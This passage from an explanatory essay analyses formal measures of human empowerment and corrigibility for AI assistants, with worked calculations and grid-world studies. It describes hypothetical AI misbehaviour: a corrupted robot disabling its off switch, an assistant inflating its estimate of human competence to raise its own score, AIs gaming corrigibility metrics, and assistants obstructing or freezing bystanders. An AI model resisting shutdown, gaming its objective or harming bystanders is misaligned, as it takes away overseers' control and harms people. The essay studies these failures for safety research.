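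To address a related problem, people's dependence on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume that at each step it has a small chance of becoming corrupted and starting to reduce human power. This should also make it much more willing to keep an off switch. Suppose a corrupted robot would leave her with a single goal forever unless she destroyed it at the next step, which would return her to 90 goals. Even if she presses the destroy button by mistake one step in 100, far above the limit in the table, the robot leaves the button working if it assumes a chance of corruption above about 1 in 176,000 per step.

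This is encouraging, because making even a small allowance for human mistakes changes the result. But the example assumes that the button still works after the robot becomes corrupted, and a robot trying to reduce her power would disable it first. It would be safer to build the button so that the robot can't disable it. Her access to it would then be a fixed constraint that doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of its value to her.

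### The robot, the key and the door

The only experiment in the 2025 version used a small grid with one robot and one simulated human. The human wanted to reach a green square, but a locked door blocked the way and only the robot could open it. The robot didn't know about the green square. It treated every open square as a possible goal, with z = 2 and both discount factors at 0.99.

The researchers first trained a model of how the human would move toward each possible goal. They then kept that model fixed while the robot learned which actions increased the human's long-term power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the human's way.

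The last step is the most interesting, because a robot rewarded only for getting the door open could have stayed in the doorway. But with five successes in five runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 55% at 95% confidence. The task also doesn't distinguish this measure from simpler ones, since Franzmeyer and colleagues had already trained an assistant by counting reachable states, and it learned to open a door and, with a long enough horizon, to clear a tunnel.

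Nothing on the grid could harm the human, and no action permanently removed options, so the experiment didn't test the menu result, the coma pill or the two buttons, where the goal-based measure and plain counting give different results. A natural next step would be to put something fatal behind the door and vary how often the simulated human walks into it. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments, and the 2026 version leaves experiments to a companion paper.

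### Errors in the behavior model

In the grid experiment, the robot's model of the human was accurate because the simulated human was that same model. Heitzig and Potham's warning about "wishful thinking" applies to the real world, where an assistant can score well by overestimating people's competence.

In the menu example, suppose a person's rationality is 3 but the assistant believes it is 5. It then offers her 147 options and expects her to get what she wants half the time, which would give her 5.2 bits of power. In fact she succeeds 12% of the time and has 1.1 bits, less than half of what she would have had with 19 options. The error lowers her actual power but raises the assistant's estimate of it, so a system that could influence its own behavior model would have a reason to make this kind of error.

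Heitzig and Potham say problems could arise from several sources, including how the world model is trained, how detailed its description of the world is, and which possible goals are chosen. They add that some predictions change the behavior they describe. For example, a person who learns that the assistant considers her reliable may become less careful. They want outsiders to try to break the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

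The robot also maximizes its score only softly, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. A parameter β controls how strongly the robot prefers better actions. At β = 5, the value in the grid experiment, an action that scores one bit below the best is 32 times less likely. This limits how hard the robot exploits an error in its model, but the robot also sometimes takes actions with lower scores.

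An example from Heitzig and Potham shows why soft maximization can be dangerous. A robot opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls some part of the world. It gives a human the switches whose labels she can read and keeps the rest, which is most of them, because handing over switches she can't use would waste time. The robot ends up with more power than she has. If some of the switches destroy the world, soft maximization gives the robot a small chance of flipping one. It should stop opening boxes when this risk outweighs the benefit, but a low β makes its choices more random, so it may open another anyway. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it will make many mistakes later and then act with fewer.

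### Counting only influence over the assistant

A narrower kind of measure avoids counting most levers in the first place. It covers a person's influence over the assistant and ignores her influence over everything else. Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, proposed one for corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The measure is

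max I(human's policy now; AI's policy at a later step)

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the human's policy. This is channel capacity again, but the message now has to arrive in the AI's own rules of behavior. If a person can reprogram the AI with any of eight policies, the score is 3 bits. If the AI disables the terminal she would use, the score is 0. An AI that copies her movements also scores 0 if she can't change the policy of copying. The demolition button adds nothing, because pressing it leaves the AI's policy as it was.

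That removes the incentive to hand out dangerous tools, but the measure still counts possibilities regardless of how good they are. One commenter imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Letting people choose among all the good policies scores about 100 bits, while letting them choose among all the bad ones scores 166, so the AI scores higher by offering only bad policies. Another commenter pointed out that the AI could score well by accepting changes to its behavior in situations that never occur. Turner noted that the score can stay high even if the AI kills the person just before making the change she asked for. He offered the measure as a way to describe one part of corrigibility and called it "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against."

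In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training AI systems with one overriding objective, "empowering designated human principals to guide, correct, and control them." Potham also coauthored the goal-based measure, and the two proposals differ most over the off switch. Under the goal-based measure, the robot preserves its off switch only if the calculation favors doing so. Under the corrigibility proposal, keeping the AI correctable is the whole objective, so no separate task competes with it.

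This seems the better starting point for an off switch, but it has been hard to put into mathematics. Harms proposed a formula that measured how much better things go, by a given set of values, when a person's action expresses those values than when it expresses different ones. He later withdrew it. An AI could raise its score by making the second case worse, and he found that a sufficiently capable AI would have a reason to ruin the world in ordinary use, when people's actions match their real values.

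### The obedient assistant as a lever

Even with a perfect measure of a person's control over the assistant, one command can have a very large effect if the assistant is capable and carries out any order. The assistant has no reason to offer her the demolition button, but it demolishes the building if she tells it to, because refusing would reduce her influence over it. If she can give eight different orders, refusing one reduces that influence by log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits, whichever order it is.

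Harms calls the agenda "extremely dangerous" and lists the creation of "amoral" agents among its risks, according to Wilbin's summary of their interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks slowing down research on AI capabilities would be much wiser, if it were possible.

In a discussion on *Nina Panickssery's Shortform*, one participant argued that developers could make an AI fully corrigible and still prevent catastrophic misuse by restricting who has full access to its inputs. Another asked who those people would be and what would stop them from doing terrible things. Concentrating power in one assistant helps against outsiders, because one powerful assistant is easier to guard than a thousand dangerous tools. But it doesn't constrain the people with access, and it makes their mistakes more serious.

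A short list of forbidden orders would help with the worst cases and would barely reduce a person's influence by this measure. If she can give a million different orders, refusing one lowers her influence by about 0.0000014 bits, although a broad ban would lower it more.

Control can also mean something narrower than full obedience, such as the power to shut an AI down. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a property called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behavior, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. An assistant that must stop when told to, but may refuse other orders, gives its user much less power than one that must obey every order, because stopping usually does less than a capable assistant could do on command. A surgical robot is an exception, since it can kill a patient by stopping halfway through an operation.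 Somebody would have to design a safe way for it to finish or hand over the work in advance.

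## Options that can harm other people

Restricting what a user can order protects other people as well as her. The usual human-empowerment objective doesn't protect them, because it counts only one person's options. Suppose the ninth button on the panel demolishes a neighbor's house instead of the building she is in. It still adds 0.17 bits to her empowerment, and the calculation leaves out the neighbor's loss. Unlike a button that would kill her, this one removes none of her later options, so even an assistant that plans ahead gives it to her no matter how likely she is to press it.

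The threat of punishment only partly changes this. Suppose she would lose all her options if the police caught her. With eight ordinary outcomes and a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant withholds the button if the chance that she presses it and gets caught is more than 1 in 1,750 per step. If the police catch half of all offenders, the assistant withholds it when her chance of pressing it is above about 1 in 870 per step. If they catch one in a hundred, that threshold rises to about 1 in 17. The assistant therefore has a reason to prefer weapons that are hard to trace. Cannell told the critic who worried about garage-built nuclear weapons that such cases are trade-offs within empowerment, but that answer doesn't help if the assistant is rewarded for only one person's empowerment.

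### What happens to a bystander

An assistant can also harm other people without giving anyone a weapon. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested how an assistant that serves one person affects a bystander in the same space. The simulations used 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a goal square, and whenever one arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The assistant didn't know the goals. It learned by trial and error to maximize the user's effective empowerment, and the bystander's empowerment was never part of its reward.

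To measure a person's empowerment, the researchers ran many three-step simulations of each of her possible first moves, with everyone moving at random after that move. They calculated how many bits of information her first move provided about where she ended up. This is about 0.7 bits for someone with five possible moves and nothing in the way, and 0 for someone who can't move. They added up the bystander's scores over an episode of 50 steps, counting later steps slightly less. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

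They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and also trained assistants to pursue the user's inferred goal instead of her empowerment. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
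| Move any box without being on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

These rates count any loss, however small. In the layouts with the largest losses, the bystander could often do almost nothing useful. One assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it.

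The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two assistants that could move any box. The researchers suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal freezes the bystander because her movements can interfere with that goal. The empowerment calculation already assumes that she moves at random, so an assistant maximizing empowerment has less reason to stop her. They also suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. This would explain why the rate under empowerment maximization fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant gained that ability.

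The paper's theorem gives a condition for disempowerment. Call an action a trade-off if it helps the user and costs the bystander at least δ bits of present and future empowerment. Let η be how many more trade-offs the trained assistant makes than the random one, with later ones discounted, and let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. She loses overall if

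ηδ > ε

For example, ten extra trade-offs that each reduce her empowerment by 0.3 bits outweigh gains of 2 bits elsewhere. This is mostly arithmetic, but it shows why the same layout can be harmful with one assistant but not with another.

The comparison with a random assistant makes some of the rates hard to interpret. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user, while a random assistant would sometimes move it by accident. This counts as disempowerment in the study, although the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people also sometimes freezes the bystander, which may partly explain the low figure of 27%.

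To reduce this harm, the researchers trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, so the layout evidently matters a lot too. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts, by about 0.78 standard deviations, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how to weight each person's empowerment correctly, and that with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

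Adding both people's empowerment with equal weight would at least count the neighbor's loss. If a weapon adds 0.17 bits for its holder and its use costs a neighbor 3 bits forever, a patient assistant withholds the weapon when the probability of use is above 1 in 1,750 per step. The limit is the same for a button that would kill the holder herself. The experiment didn't test this, because only the assistant could freeze anyone and the user had no means of harming the bystander.

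### One lever in many hands

A risk that seems small for one person can be large for a population. Suppose 1,000 people each have a lever that can cause a catastrophe, and each misuses it with probability 1 in 10,000 per period, independently of the others. The probability that a period passes without misuse is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The chance of at least one misuse is therefore 9.5% in one period and 63% over ten. To keep the one-period chance below 0.5%, each holder's probability of misuse would have to be under about 1 in 200,000 per period.

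This calculation assumes that everyone is equally risky in every period. Suppose instead that one person in 10,000 would misuse the lever immediately and nobody else ever would. The chance that a random thousand people includes no such person is again 0.905, but if the first period passes safely, all later periods will too. Screening could remove much of this kind of risk, but it would do little about lapses that could happen to anyone.

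Now suppose each of the 1,000 people has a separate assistant, and any misuse of a lever kills everyone, including the holder. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is well below the limit of 1 in 1,750 for a fatal button, so all 1,000 assistants hand over a lever. Taking the other holders into account makes each assistant *more* willing, because a person's future options are worth less if she already faces a 9.5% chance per step of being killed by someone else. The highest risk her assistant accepts from her own lever then rises to about 1 in 150.

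In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people worldwide) would, even if they were certain to be punished. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology, civilization is extremely likely to be devastated unless governments become far better at preventing attacks and cooperating with each other. He doesn't claim this is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

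Bostrom also argues that making people less violent wouldn't help much. Halving the number of potential attackers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. A group of 8,000 covers 3.9 of these tenfold ranges and a group of 4,000 covers 3.6, so halving the group reduces the risk by about 8%.

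He thinks policing that intercepts attacks before they happen might work. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. He mostly leaves aside the drawbacks of such surveillance because they are well known. An assistant that maximizes option counts would make this problem worse, since it would earn reward for spreading the lever and lose reward for supporting restrictions on its use.

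The main reply is that new abilities can also help defenders. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that how dangerous an invention is doesn't depend only on the laws of physics. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis," which holds that such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely.

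Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give a more specific reason for hope. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later. A toy calculation (not their model) shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p. Only flaws that attackers find and defenders miss are dangerous, so the expected number is

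100 × p × (1 − p)

This is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and about 1 when p is 0.99. Giving everyone a much better tool for finding flaws could therefore make software safer, even though some people would use it for attacks.

This reply works well for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it. It is weaker for weapons that have no good defense, and Bostrom notes that nuclear weapons may be among them. The reply also depends on somebody building the defenses. A greedy assistant has a reason to give its user a tool for breaking into computers but not to give her a patch, because a patch adds no new option. A patient assistant has some reason to provide the patch, since it protects her later options, but it would still provide the tool.

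### Humanity as one agent

Cannell suggested that an AI could empower humanity as a whole, perhaps by calculating empowerment as if everyone were a single coordinated agent. He wasn't sure this would work, and thought the AI might also need an approximate solution to the problem of governance. If A₁ to Aₙ are the actions of n people, the measure becomes

max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S')

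The maximum is over all ways of choosing everyone's actions together.

This removes some bad incentives. If one person has a demolition button, humanity can already demolish the building, so giving 999 others the same button adds nothing. An assistant also gains nothing by keeping a nine-member committee evenly divided, because the members together control the decision however they vote.

Treating humanity as a single coordinated agent leaves misuse by individual members out of the calculation, because such an agent never attacks itself. The first demolition button still adds to the score, and an AI has no reason to prefer keeping one button in a locked vault to putting one in every home. The measure also doesn't depend on how power is distributed among people. If 1,000 switches have independent effects, humanity has 1,000 bits of empowerment whether each of 1,000 people controls one switch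 or a dictator controls them all.

Cannell acknowledged that an AI empowering humanity as a whole might accept some suicides, because they wouldn't lower humanity's total empowerment much. The same is true of murders, as long as the survivors can still do everything that humanity could do before.

### Adding up individual power

Heitzig and Potham keep people separate and combine their individual goal-based power into an aggregate:

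P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−xI)

Here I is one person's power in bits, the sum runs over all people, and x is inequality aversion. The term 2^(−xI) can be read as a person's shortfall. At x = 1, it is 1 for someone with 0 bits, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1/4 for someone with 2. The aggregate rises when the total shortfall falls, so an extra bit counts for more for someone with little power.

The formula penalizes some threats. Suppose two people have 2 bits each, so their shortfalls add up to 1/2 and P is 1. If one of them gets a weapon and uses threats to take one bit of power from the other, they have 3 bits and 1 bit, their shortfalls add up to 5/8, and P falls to 0.68. A plain sum of bits would stay at 4. But because the formula rewards equality however people bring it about, P would rise from 0.68 to 1 if someone with 1 bit used a weapon to take one bit from someone with 3.

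Heitzig and Potham also wanted to protect a person's last bit, meaning her last choice between two options. Taking it away raises her shortfall from 2^(−x) to 1. Another person who starts with 1 bit has a shortfall of 2^(−x), and no amount of extra power can reduce it by more than that. The gains of k such people therefore can't make up for her loss if

k × 2^(−x) ≤ 1 − 2^(−x), or k ≤ 2ˣ − 1

At x = 1, one other person's gain can never outweigh the loss, but the gains of two people can. At x = 3, the gains of up to seven people cannot outweigh it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* recommends x = 1 and compares this protection to a minimal individual right.

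The right is weak because small gains for others can override it. At x = 1, raising two people from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 bits each is enough to do so. At x = 3, it takes the same increase for eight people. x would have to be about 20 to protect one person's last bit against the gains of a million others who start with 1 bit. Trade-offs are even easier above the last bit. At x = 1, the assistant can take one of a person's many options if it gives two to someone equally powerful, or five to someone with twice as many.

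For weapons, Heitzig and Potham predict that inequality aversion will make their robot even less willing to provide the means to harm others than the means of self-harm. To test this, suppose a weapon gives its holder one more option and can kill one other person, who has eight options. At a discount factor of 0.99, with the formula's other aversion parameters set to 1, the robot provides the weapon if the probability of use per step is below these limits:

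| Holder's options before getting the weapon | Limit at x = 1 | Limit at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 110 |
| 2 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 8 | 1 in 6,200 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 3.4 billion |

Inequality aversion makes the robot very reluctant to arm people who already have many options, which is useful if the main fear is that powerful people will become more dangerous. But the robot is fairly willing to arm someone with only one option, and more willing when x is higher. For a holder with eight options at x = 1, the limit is the same as in the coma example, so the robot treats the holder killing an equally powerful neighbor the same as self-harm.

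The result also depends on the victim's power. Someone with eight options loses 3 bits by dying, but a person with only one option already has a score of 0, so her death wouldn't change the aggregate. The robot would therefore let someone kill her at any x. The formula prioritizes raising the power of the least powerful, but it gives their lives no value apart from that power.

The dead also have to stay in the sum, because otherwise killing someone can raise P. At x = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate P of 2 bits. Suppose one kills the other. If the victim still counts, with 0 bits, P falls to −0.17, but if the victim is dropped from the sum, P rises to 3. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human, and both issues can affect who is included in the sum.

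The aggregate solves the problem of many holders if the behavior model is accurate. Suppose 1,000 people have eight options each, and each could receive a lever that kills all of them. At x = 1, each person's assistant would weigh 1,000 deaths against that person's one extra option, so it would provide the lever only if the probability of misuse was below about 1 in 6 million per step. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would be far too high.

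Heitzig and Potham's treatment of other people's behavior isn't accurate in this sense. As with the coma pill, averaging over all possible goals would make the robot expect murder far too often and withhold kitchen knives. They also acknowledge that they didn't investigate people's ability to influence each other's power, and a weapon provides that ability. A robot using their aggregate would need realistic estimates of how often people harm one another and a separate limit on weapons to protect victims who have little power to lose.
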